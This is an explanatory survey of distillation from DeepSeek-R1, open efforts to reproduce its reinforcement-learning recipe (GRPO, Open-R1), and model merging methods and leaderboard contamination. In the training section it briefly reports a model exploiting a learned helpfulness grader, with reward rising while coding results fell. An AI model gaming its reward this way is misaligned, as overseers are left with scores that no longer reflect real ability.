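The models distilled from R1 appear to refute Gudibande and colleagues, who had found two years earlier that models imitating ChatGPT copied its style but gained little or no ability. In one of their examples, ChatGPT and the imitator answered a technical question with the same layout, from overview to summary, but almost everything in the imitator's answer was wrong. Raters still judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

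One experiment in that study had a different result. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of a single benchmark of facts from Wikipedia. A model trained only on those pairs improved sharply on the benchmark and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. Imitation worked for this narrow task but did not reproduce ChatGPT's general abilities.

R1's students mostly fit this pattern. They do best on mathematics and code, which their training set was full of, and worst on GPQA, which it barely covered. But the 2023 study's prediction that broad imitation would need a dataset approaching the scale of pretraining was too pessimistic for reasoning. DeepSeek distilled R1 using about 1/4,000 as many tokens as Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2.5-72B.

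The largest dataset in the 2023 study had 150 million tokens, and DeepSeek's 2025 dataset was about 29 times as large. The 2023 dataset came mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, and nobody had checked the answers. DeepSeek's examples included the teacher's full working, and automatic checks had removed the wrong ones. DeepSeek's students also started from much better base models. Because all of this changed together, we can't tell from the two results which change mattered most. The 2023 advice to work on better base models still looks sound, though, since DeepSeek gave all its students the same data and the larger ones generally scored higher.

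### How much compute distillation saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI roughly estimated that a developer who trains on a stronger model's outputs can reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though it described its evidence as patchy.

Part of Epoch's evidence comes from models distilled from R1. Epoch estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score by several times, and for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude. That wide difference made Epoch wary of relying on single benchmarks, so it looked for broader evidence. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough that they plausibly have several times fewer weights than the originals, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The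 models distilled from R1 used 4 billion tokens, which also suggests that a developer doesn't need much data.

Olmo 3 used fewer tokens and the mini models have fewer weights, but Epoch AI says it isn't clear how either saving converts into compute. Ai2 made other improvements besides distillation, so the sixfold figure is an upper limit on what distillation saved. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its mini models. The votes are also weak evidence, because style easily impressed the raters in 2023, and the mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall.

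DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's students on text, not on the teacher's probabilities as a note in Epoch's essay states. This makes the case more relevant to outsiders, because the students reached those scores with the same kind of data that a closed lab's customers can get.

An estimate like this also leaves out the cost of the teacher model. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 chip-hours, worth roughly $10,000 at rental prices, creating the dataset. Training R1 and the preliminary model R1-Zero took another 142,000 chip-hours, on top of a base model that DeepSeek had already paid for. Distillation is cheap for later developers, so it helps others get a capability sooner, but it doesn't make the capability first appear any sooner.

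The savings have other limits. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities, and it expects developers will still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. A closed lab can also prevent outsiders from distilling its best model by keeping it private or selling it only to chosen customers.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

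Training a student model only to match its teacher does not push it to become better than the teacher. The loss is lowest when the two models give identical probabilities, at which point the student makes the same mistakes as often as the teacher. A smaller student usually performs worse than its teacher. A student can surpass its teacher if the training material is better than the teacher's typical answer.

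An automatic checker can help a student outperform its teacher. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of its attempts. With eight attempts per problem, it will solve about 94% of the problems at least once (1 − 0.7⁸). If a developer trains the student only on the correct attempts, the student may solve such problems more than 30% of the time. This works only for problems whose answers a computer can verify, such as sums with a definite result or code with tests.

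DeepSeek used distillation in training R1 itself. An intermediate version of the model generated 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then trained the original base model on these examples, after filtering, and on 200,000 others, so the student was the same size as its teacher. The student scored 78.1% on AIME against the teacher's 74.0%, and its coding contest rating rose from 1,687 to 1,746. Its MATH score fell from 95.9% to 95.4%, and its GPQA score rose by half a point. The gains were small and uneven, and the 200,000 other examples may account for some of them.

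Several teachers can also be better than one. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models that differed only in their random starting weights, then taught a single model of the same size to match their averaged predictions. This student classified 60.8% of short slices of sound correctly, compared with 58.9% for a model trained in the normal way, as each teacher was, and 61.1% for the average of all ten. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a student outperformed its single teacher, which was the same size, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

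So a student can pass its teacher, but the examples are narrow, and in each of them the same company trained both models. A community would advance the frontier this way only if its student passed the best model in the world at something, and none of these experiments comes close to that. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 cautioned that relying too heavily on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others to make the breakthroughs.

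### The dispute over Chinese companies

The political dispute over distillation concerns companies rather than open communities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Based on the 10 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly had with Claude, Epoch AI estimated that the company collected perhaps 100 billion tokens, more than 20 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, and American officials raised the practice with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. The Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but they made no concrete commitments. In September the American government publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale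 distillation, and on the last day of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). DeepSeek had already acknowledged in its R1 paper that the web pages used to pretrain its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. It denied deliberately adding such text in the late "cooldown" phase of pretraining.

The Reuters review, carried by The Straits Times in November, covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry. In the government documents, officials encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but did not tell companies to distil American models. How much of China's progress this explains is disputed. One American official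 said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and neither side offered a measurement. In a DeepSeek experiment that partly addresses this question, Guo and colleagues took a 7-billion-weight mathematics model that Alibaba had released before o1 existed, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. It scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Some reasoning ability can therefore develop without a teacher, but the distilled student of about the same size, built on a newer Qwen model, scored 55.5%.

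## Reproducing reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1

Distilling R1 produces a smaller and usually weaker version of it, so a team that wants to build something better has to know how DeepSeek trained R1 to reason. DeepSeek published only part of that method in January 2025, and universities, start-ups and individuals spent the following months trying to rebuild the rest.

### What DeepSeek published and what it kept

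DeepSeek released the weights of R1, six models distilled from it, and R1-Zero, a related model trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone. It also released code for running the models and a paper describing the training. About two weeks later, Meyer (2025) reported in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner* that the company had outlined its method but withheld the recipe and the datasets.

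Some of the missing detail came out later. In September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to clarify technical points, including what kinds of data it had used. One reviewer was Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, which had been trying to reproduce R1 since January. A January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1* gives settings and costs for each stage of training. It also says the training data are public, but has "xxx" where the web address should be.

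The data matter because they took a lot of work to make, and an outsider without them has to repeat that work. For its programming examples, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder. Neither site publishes its test cases, so DeepSeek had one of its older models write programs that generate tests. It discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then kept the tests that caught known wrong solutions.

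DeepSeek published two methods that failed, which probably saved other people some time. It tried scoring each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was right. It also tried a tree search like the one used by the Go program AlphaGo, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game.

### How the training works

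R1-Zero's training needs questions whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out its reasoning and puts the final answer in a set format so that a program can find it. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek added a second reward for following the format.

DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade answers to the reasoning problems, because a model in training learns to exploit such a grader. When DeepSeek trained a model with a grader for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces problems got worse.

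The algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the weights is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. DeepSeek had introduced it eleven months before R1, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the others in the group. Answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets a score called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the question asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which is 210, and the model answers four times.

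| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 210 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 200 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 400 | 0 | −0.58 |

When only one of the four answers is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer scores 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73. Training then makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the others less likely. If three of the four were right, each right answer would score only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. When a fraction p of the group is correct, a right answer scores √((1 − p) / p), so a success on a hard question has a larger effect than a success on an easy one.

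If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.) DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If a model solves a question in 1% of attempts, all 16 will be wrong about 85% of the time. At 15.6%, R1-Zero's score on the AIME exam when training began, the chance is about 7%. GRPO therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

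The full objective adds two brakes:

J = average of [ min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D ]

The ratio ρ is the probability the updated model gives to an answer divided by the probability the model gave it when it wrote the answer. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, for example, a right answer stops contributing to the weight update once the model has become 1.2 times as likely to write it. D measures how far the model has moved from a saved earlier copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that distance. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which lets ρ rise to 11. DeepSeek found that a low limit cut off learning on many tokens and a higher one risked instability. Someone reproducing R1 without knowing this setting could easily have picked a much lower one.

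An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates how good an answer is by training a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward from any point in the text. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this means holding two copies of the model in memory instead of three, which helps teams with few chips. However, GRPO needs more answers per question, since an answer's score depends entirely on the others in its group.

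DeepSeekMath had used GRPO on a model with 7 billion weights, with 64 answers per question and a trained network as the grader. The model reached 51.7% on the MATH benchmark. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used automatic checks, a far larger base model and much longer answers. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its accuracy on the hardest MATH problems rose from roughly 55% to 90%. DeepSeek also described an "aha moment", in which an intermediate version stopped partway through a solution, wrote "wait" and went back over its steps.

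According to Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a progress report from early February 2025, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those behind o1. So the approach was probably not new to OpenAI, then at the frontier, but DeepSeek's paper made it available to everyone else.

### Open-R1 and its three steps

Hugging Face, the company that runs the Hub, started the Open-R1 project about a week after R1 came out. It counts as part of the open community here, though it has far more hardware than a hobbyist. The project's public page, *Open R1*, set out three steps. Step 1 was to reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models by building a good dataset from R1's answers. Step 2 was to repeat the pure reinforcement learning that had produced R1-Zero. Step 3 was to go from a base model to a finished reasoning model through several stages, as DeepSeek had done for R1.

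The early work was mostly engineering. R1's answers averaged about 6,000 tokens, and some ran past 20,000. R1 fitted on 16 high-end H100 chips, but that set-up could handle only eight requests at once, so the team moved to 32 chips, which could handle 32. When the team sent questions in batches, the chips sat idle because every batch had to wait for its slowest answer. The team solved this by sending a new question as soon as an old one finished.

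On 10 February the project released 220,000 of R1's worked solutions to mathematics problems. On 26 May it released Mixture-of-Thoughts, a dataset of 350,000 verified traces (R1's written-out reasoning, with the answer) in mathematics, coding and science. It trained OpenR1-Distill-7B on this data, starting from the same Qwen base model that DeepSeek had used for its own 7-billion-weight student, and declared step 1 complete.

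| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | 52.7% | 89.0% | 52.8% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 51.3% | 93.5% | 52.4% | 37.4% |

LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming contest problems. OpenR1's copy scores slightly higher than DeepSeek's 7B student on three tests and lower on MATH, but some of the differences are smaller than the measurement error. AIME has only 30 problems. DeepSeek reported 55.5% on it for its student, while Hugging Face measured 50.8% and 51.3% for the same model in two separate measurements. OpenR1's 52.7% falls inside that range, so the two models are about level.

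OpenR1-Distill-7B's shortfall on MATH looks real, because it scores below all four measurements of DeepSeek's student, which range from 91.8% to 94.5%. One plausible reason is that DeepSeek used about 395,000 mathematics examples, more than the whole Open-R1 dataset contains.

This gave people the dataset and training scripts for a single machine with eight chips, so they can now change the mix of subjects, drop bad examples or start from another model, and see what happens. It gave nobody a new capability, since anyone had been able to download DeepSeek's equally good student model since January. Step 1 also depended on R1 as the teacher, so it copied R1's results without repeating the process that created R1.

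Steps 2 and 3 were meant to repeat that process, and there is no sign that Hugging Face finished either. In February 2025 Tunstall told Meyer that a first end-to-end demonstration of the method was a few weeks away. In May 2026 the project's page still marked only step 1 as complete and described the project as a work in progress. Its latest news item was a year old.

Hugging Face had added the GRPO algorithm to TRL, its free training library, by the start of February 2025, and Open-R1 has a working script for it, so the algorithm did not hold the project back. Step 2 also called for large new sets of checkable questions and a long training run on a big model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for 198 hours, which would cost about $202,000 at rental prices. This is a lot for a volunteer project, but other start-ups have spent much more, so money alone may not explain the gap.

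Step 3 would have been harder to copy because R1's training stages had conflicting effects. R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples that people had helped edit. The resulting version scored only 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Further reinforcement learning and fine-tuning brought the score back up to R1's final level. On GPQA, the finished R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero, at 71.5% compared with 75.8%. Without DeepSeek's data, a reproducer would have to balance readability and performance by trial and error.

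### The student that beat R1

As part of the project, Hugging Face released about 100,000 of R1's solutions to 10,000 Codeforces problems in March 2025, and a new test built from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It reported that a 32-billion-weight model trained on the Codeforces solutions did better than R1 on the olympiad problems, and that a Qwen model with 7 billion weights did better than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

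This result goes further than DeepSeek's and Google's experiments with students that outperformed their teachers, because an outside group trained the student, rather than the company that made the teacher. It also suggests that a model specialized in one area can beat a much larger general model in that area. R1 was also trained on mathematics, science, writing and conversation, while the student trained heavily on contest programming.

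The result is best described as low-cost specialisation rather than a capability advance. R1 was not the best programming model available even when it came out. In DeepSeek's own tests, its Codeforces rating was 2,029, compared with 2,061 for OpenAI's o1. Beating R1 on one set of olympiad problems doesn't show that the student model could beat o1, and Hugging Face designed both the training data and the test. People with modest hardware got a strong contest-programming model that they could run themselves, perhaps some months before a company would have given them one.

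### Cheaper and smaller efforts

Hugging Face's February 2025 report lists a dozen or so other projects, most of them under way within two weeks of R1's release. Some people repeated the reinforcement learning on a very small scale, while others collected reasoning examples and used them for fine-tuning.

| Project | Starting model | Method | Size or cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Brown's demonstration | Llama, 1 billion weights | GRPO | Minimal | A small version of the learning curve |
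| TinyZero | Base model, 3 billion weights | Reinforcement learning | Under $30 | The "aha moment" |
| Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Mathematics model, 7 billion weights | Reinforcement learning | Not given | Reasoning emerged during training |
| Sky-T1-32B-Preview, from Berkeley | 32 billion weights | Fine-tuning on 17,000 examples | Under $450 | An early imitation of o1's style of reasoning |
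| Bespoke-Stratos | Qwen, 7 and 32 billion weights | Fine-tuning on 17,000 answers from R1 | Not given | The Sky-T1 method with R1 as teacher |
| OpenThoughts | None, as it is a dataset | Collecting reasoning examples | 114,000 examples | Public data on mathematics, science, code and puzzles |

Enthusiasts saw reasoning appear in TinyZero and other small runs, which used models with 1 to 7 billion weights. DeepSeek, however, reported that pure reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights gave no meaningful improvement on AIME, and that the models started to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Task difficulty probably explains the difference. A weak model almost never solves an AIME problem, so nearly all its groups contain 16 wrong answers and GRPO has nothing to learn from. On easier problems some answers are right, so learning can begin. Similarly,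 DeepSeek found that a 7-billion-weight Qwen model already specialised in mathematics did improve on AIME.

The cheap runs showed that the effect does not require a very large model and that a student can observe it for the price of a meal. They did not show that a small model trained this way can match a large one, and DeepSeek's comparison of a distilled model with one trained by reinforcement learning alone suggests that it can't.

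The dataset projects had more practical effect. In a remark that Willison (2025) reposted a week after R1's release, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he was most surprised that around 800,000 good examples were enough to turn another model into a reasoner, and he expected people to start extracting them from R1. They did so almost at once and often needed fewer. In one public dataset, from the Magpie project, Llama models generated the questions and a model distilled from R1 generated the answers, so models trained on it learned from R1 only indirectly.

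All of these datasets except Sky-T1's early one depended on a model that DeepSeek had paid to train. Tunstall told Meyer that he hoped the various groups could collectively "decipher the secrets of R1". The groups worked out how to use R1 fairly quickly but were much slower to work out how to make the next one.

### Whether the training adds ability or draws it out

A group with well-designed problems and reliable ways to check answers might push an ordinary base model past the frontier if reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. If it only helps the model use abilities it gained in pretraining, the company with the best base model has a head start that better reinforcement learning can't remove.

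DeepSeek mostly takes the second view, writing that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential" and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can unlock it. It pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek thinks this taught the model to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then find and strengthen the good ones. The failure of its smaller models supports this, as does the fact that GRPO can only reward answers the model has already written.

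Some of the best evidence for this view comes from SimpleQA, a test of obscure factual knowledge that has little to do with reasoning. DeepSeek's base model answered 20.1% of the questions correctly, and R1-Zero, built on the same base, answered 30.3%. R1-Zero's extra training consisted of mathematics, coding and logic problems, which can't have taught it much trivia. The additional facts were almost certainly in the base model already, and R1-Zero had become better at retrieving them.

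The jump on AIME is harder to interpret, because a base model does badly on exams partly from never having learned to answer questions in an orderly way. DeepSeek's V3 chatbot, built on the same base without this long course of reinforcement learning, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's 77.9% is about double that, which is still a large gain but much smaller than the fivefold rise from the base model's 15.6%.

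The opposing argument is that many small gains can add up to something new. Suppose solving a hard problem requires a model to check its work and to try a second approach when the first fails, and the base model does each of these 1% of the time. It would do both in about one answer in 10,000, so a group of 16 answers would almost never include a correct one. Easier problems need only one of these habits, and about 15% of groups on such a problem would include a correct answer. If training on the easier problems raised each habit to 50%, the model would then solve the hard problem about a quarter of the time. The base model already had both habits but almost never combined them, and whether combining them counts as a new ability is largely a matter of definition.

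R1-Zero's behaviour fits this picture fairly well. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "retry" and "verify" in its answers, and they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Because such habits appeared late, it seems more likely that the model developed them in stages than that it had them from the start.

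A fair test would compare how often the base model and the trained model solve a problem at least once in many attempts. If the base model eventually solves the same problems, training has made it more reliable without enabling it to solve new ones. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on a single attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. The base model's score over 64 attempts would show how much of that ability was new. DeepSeek gave GPT-4o 64 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer, which raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. This shows that extra attempts are a poor substitute for reasoning, but a majority vote discards a right answer that appears only once, so it can't show which problems the model was able to solve.

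Communities start from what a base model can sometimes do, and companies make the strongest base models. DeepSeek calls extending pure reinforcement learning to tasks without a reliable checker an open challenge, so a group that relied on the method would progress fastest in mathematics and code.

### The recipe that nobody had published

The reproductions described so far mostly used dense models, which use every weight to process every token. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only a few of its many sub-networks. This greatly reduces the compute needed to run a large model, but it appears to make reinforcement learning harder to keep stable, since DeepSeek credits one of its core researchers with work on that problem.

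Lambert wrote in *How open model ecosystems compound* (12 May 2026) that "no truly open recipe exists" for reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models at scale. Sixteen months after R1, the public had the weights of such models, a paper on how DeepSeek trained one and a free implementation of GRPO, but, according to Lambert, no complete public method for repeating that training at full size.

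Lambert blames companies for taking an open-source training library, improving it privately and selling the better version, so that the fully open tools newcomers start with fall behind. He names two partly closed services that try to fill the gap, Tinker from the start-up Thinking Machines and Lab from Prime Intellect, but doubts that they are open enough for others to build on in the long run.

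Lambert also explains that a missing recipe is expensive because most of a developer's compute goes to experiments. Studies by Ai2 and Epoch AI estimate that research and experiments use about 80% of it, with wide margins of error, and the final training run only 20%. DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1-Zero, the fine-tuning data and R1 covers only the final runs. If the same ratio held there, which is a guess, the experiments behind them would have cost about another $1.2 million. An outsider with an open recipe could skip much of that. Lambert says Chinese companies already save each other some of this expense by publishing detailed technical reports. Closed labs can read the same reports, but he expects them to benefit less because they are some months ahead.

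Lambert's remark may be out of date. IFM's K2 Horizon release from September or the training tools Ai2 announced at the end of November would fill the gap if either provides everything needed to run reinforcement learning on a large mixture-of-experts model, including the questions and checkers. Open-R1 would be an obvious place to try such a recipe, since its second step still needs one.

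## Model merging, or combining the weights of existing models

Few outsiders have the chips, questions and checkers needed to repeat R1's training, but model merging requires none of them. Somebody downloads two or more trained models, combines their weights by arithmetic and saves the result as a new model. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pretraining a large model takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ FLOP per weight, while averaging a weight with its counterpart in another model takes three FLOP (two multiplications and an addition).

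### Why the models must share a base

The units inside a neural network have no natural order. If two teams train the same design from different random starting weights, the unit that responds to plural nouns might be in position 1 in one model and position 700 in the other, though real units seldom have such clear-cut roles. Both models work, but averaging them position by position mixes each unit with an unrelated one and usually ruins both. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) point out in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* that merging models from different bases therefore requires matching up their units first.

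Fine-tuning moves a model's weights only a short way from the base, so the units in two fine-tuned versions of the same model still line up. Interpolating between their weights also usually gives a good model. This works better the more training the two models share. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that merged models kept more of their parents' skill when the shared base model had already been instruction-tuned.

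Models built from the same base don't always merge well. He et al. cite CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat, which both descend from Llama 2 but merge badly. They attribute such failures to differences in how models split text into tokens and to small changes in architecture.

### Five ways to combine weights

Suppose a base model has only three weights, (1.0, −2.0, 0.5). One person fine-tunes it into model A, (1.6, −2.1, 0.9), and another into model B, (1.2, −1.5, −0.3).

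Plain averaging computes θ = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B for every weight, where λ sets each model's share. With λ at 0.5, the first weight becomes (1.6 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.4.

Averaging two lists of numbers that point in different directions gives a list that is a little too short, in the geometric sense. Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, corrects this by moving along an arc instead of a straight line:

θ = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] · θ_A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] · θ_B

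Here Ω is the angle between the two models and t is the fraction of the way from A to B. In the example Ω is about 27.7 degrees, so at the halfway point each model gets a coefficient of 0.515 instead of 0.5. The merged model has a length of 2.37, the mean of its parents' lengths, while the plain average has a length of 2.30.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced a method that works on changes instead of weights. Subtracting the base from a fine-tuned model gives its task vector, τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base. Model A's is (+0.6, −0.1, +0.4) and model B's is (+0.2, +0.5, −0.8). The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of these:

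θ = θ_base + λ_A·τ_A + λ_B·τ_B

If both coefficients are 0.5, this is the plain average again. If both are 1, the merged model gets each change in full. A negative coefficient can remove a skill.

Changes can also cancel each other out. A raised the third weight by 0.4 and B lowered it by 0.8, so adding them loses half of B's change and all of A's. To deal with this, *TIES-Merging* (2023) first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, assuming they are noise. In the example, this removes A's −0.1 and B's +0.2. It then adds up the remaining changes to each weight and takes the sign of the total, which is negative for the third weight (0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4). Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, so the third weight changes by B's −0.8.

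DARE randomly deletes each change in the task vectors with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p, so that the expected total stays the same. If p is 0.5 and DARE happens to keep A's first and third changes and B's second, these double to +1.2, +0.8 and +1.0, and the merge adds half of each to the base. With three weights the result depends heavily on chance, but over billions of weights the random effects mostly average out. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), which introduced DARE, found that deleting 90% of the changes and rescaling the rest barely altered a model's internal representations. Most of the changes from fine-tuning are apparently redundant, which leaves room for another model's changes.

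| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.00 | −2.00 | 0.50 |
| Model A | 1.60 | −2.10 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 1.20 | −1.50 | −0.30 |
| Plain average | 1.40 | −1.80 | 0.30 |
| SLERP, halfway | 1.44 | −1.85 | 0.31 |
| Task arithmetic, both coefficients 1 | 1.80 | −1.60 | 0.10 |
| TIES | 1.60 | −1.50 | −0.30 |
| DARE, one random draw | 1.60 | −1.50 | 0.90 |

### Mergekit and the Open LLM Leaderboard

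The start-up Arcee AI maintains mergekit, a free program that implements all these methods and can run without a graphics card. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) reports that people had used it to merge thousands of models. Many of these users entered their merges in the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models on a fixed set of benchmarks. By March 2024 merges dominated the ranking, according to *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024).

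Leaderboard users soon began to check where the scores came from. The post *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* showed that two popular fine-tuning datasets included prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's own tests. Many of the best models with 7 billion weights had either trained on these datasets or had a parent that did. Another post, *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, traced further contamination to Turdus, whose author acknowledged that the model was contaminated. Others had merged Turdus into new models, and then merged those. At the time of the post, every 7-billion-weight model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B, itself a merge, appeared to be contaminated.

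A merge inherits any test answers its parents have memorised, and its maker may not know, since the parents' training data are often private. Chance also inflates the top scores, even among merges with no memorised answers. Suppose that 1,000 merges are equally good and that their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest will score about 1.6 points too high, and people will notice that one and merge it again. Automerger, an experiment from this period, automated this by picking two of the top 20 models at random and merging them. Akiba and colleagues predicted that it would produce models that overfit the ranking's tests. Automerger's author said its purpose was less to create better models than to collect data about merging.

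The Open LLM Leaderboard's organisers asked people to label merges because merging differs from spending the compute to train a big model, as one of them wrote in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*. The site also hid merges by default, and gate369 complained in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* that this gave merges an unfairly bad name.

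On 14 March 2025 the Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and pointed readers to other rankings. It had evaluated about 11,000 models in two years, according to Fourrier, who worked on it at Hugging Face. It ranked only open models, so even a legitimate first place would not have shown that a merge had passed the frontier.

### A Japanese model that could do mathematics

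The best evidence that merging can produce a large gain comes from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, where Akiba and colleagues wanted a model that could solve school mathematics problems in Japanese. They chose three models to merge, all descended from the 7-billion-weight Mistral 7B. One was good at Japanese and the other two were good at mathematics in English.

The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the settings for a merge that combined TIES and DARE. There were only six settings, two for each of the three parent models. The algorithm tried a batch of settings, scored each merged model on 1,069 Japanese problems, and chose the next batch from around the better settings. After 1,000 trials, the researchers tested the best model on 250 different problems. They counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the working was in Japanese.

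| Model | Weights | Japanese mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 7 billion | 9.6% |
| Mathematics parents | 7 billion each | 18.4% and 30.0% |
| TIES merge with standard settings | 7 billion | 4.4% |
| TIES and DARE merge with standard settings | 7 billion | 35.2% |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 7 billion | 43.2% |
| Evolved merge | 7 billion | 52.0% |
| Evolved merge with extra layers from the Japanese parent | 10 billion | 55.2% |
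| GPT-3.5 | not public | 50.4% |
| GPT-4 | not public | 78.8% |

The evolved merge scored 22 points above its best parent, far more than chance would explain on 250 problems. The three points gained from the extra layers are within the margin of error. The merge also solved some problems that none of the parents had solved. The fine-tuning row matters because the parents were trained on the same 1,069 problems and still scored lower than the merge. Akiba and colleagues could not compare the merge with one model trained on all the parents' data because much of that data is private.

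But one of the mathematics parents scored 83.2% on similar problems in English, so it could already do the arithmetic. In some of the cases the researchers examined, a mathematics parent reasoned correctly and lost the point for writing in English. The merge therefore combined two skills that already existed in separate models, and it still scored well below GPT-4. It did spread capability to people who wanted a small Japanese model they could run themselves. Finding the merge also took computation, since the candidates wrote more than a million answers over 1,000 trials on 1,069 problems.

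The extra layers come from a cruder technique that stacks layers from different models instead of mixing their weights. In principle the models don't need to share a base, but stacking mostly fails without a search. A standard recipe for stacking the same parents scored 0%.

### The Chimera models

TNG Technology Consulting, the German company where Klagges and colleagues work, merged two of DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight models, R1 and V3-0324. V3-0324 is a March 2025 update of the V3 chatbot, which answers without long reasoning. DeepSeek developed both from the original V3.

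TNG set a share for each parent model and took a weighted average of their weights, optionally skipping any table of weights that hardly differed between the two. All the merges worked, which suggests that the parents lie in the same region of good models. Ability rose gradually with R1's share, but one change was sudden. R1 writes a marker between its reasoning and its answer, and the merges generally left it out until R1's share reached about 50.4%, above which they usually wrote it.

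The version TNG released in April 2025, R1T Chimera, uses a simpler method than averaging weights. It takes all its experts (sub-networks that each handle only some of the tokens) from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. It performed about as well as R1 while writing around 40% fewer tokens, so each answer costs roughly 40% less. A month later, He and colleagues still listed merging a general model with a reasoning model as an open question.

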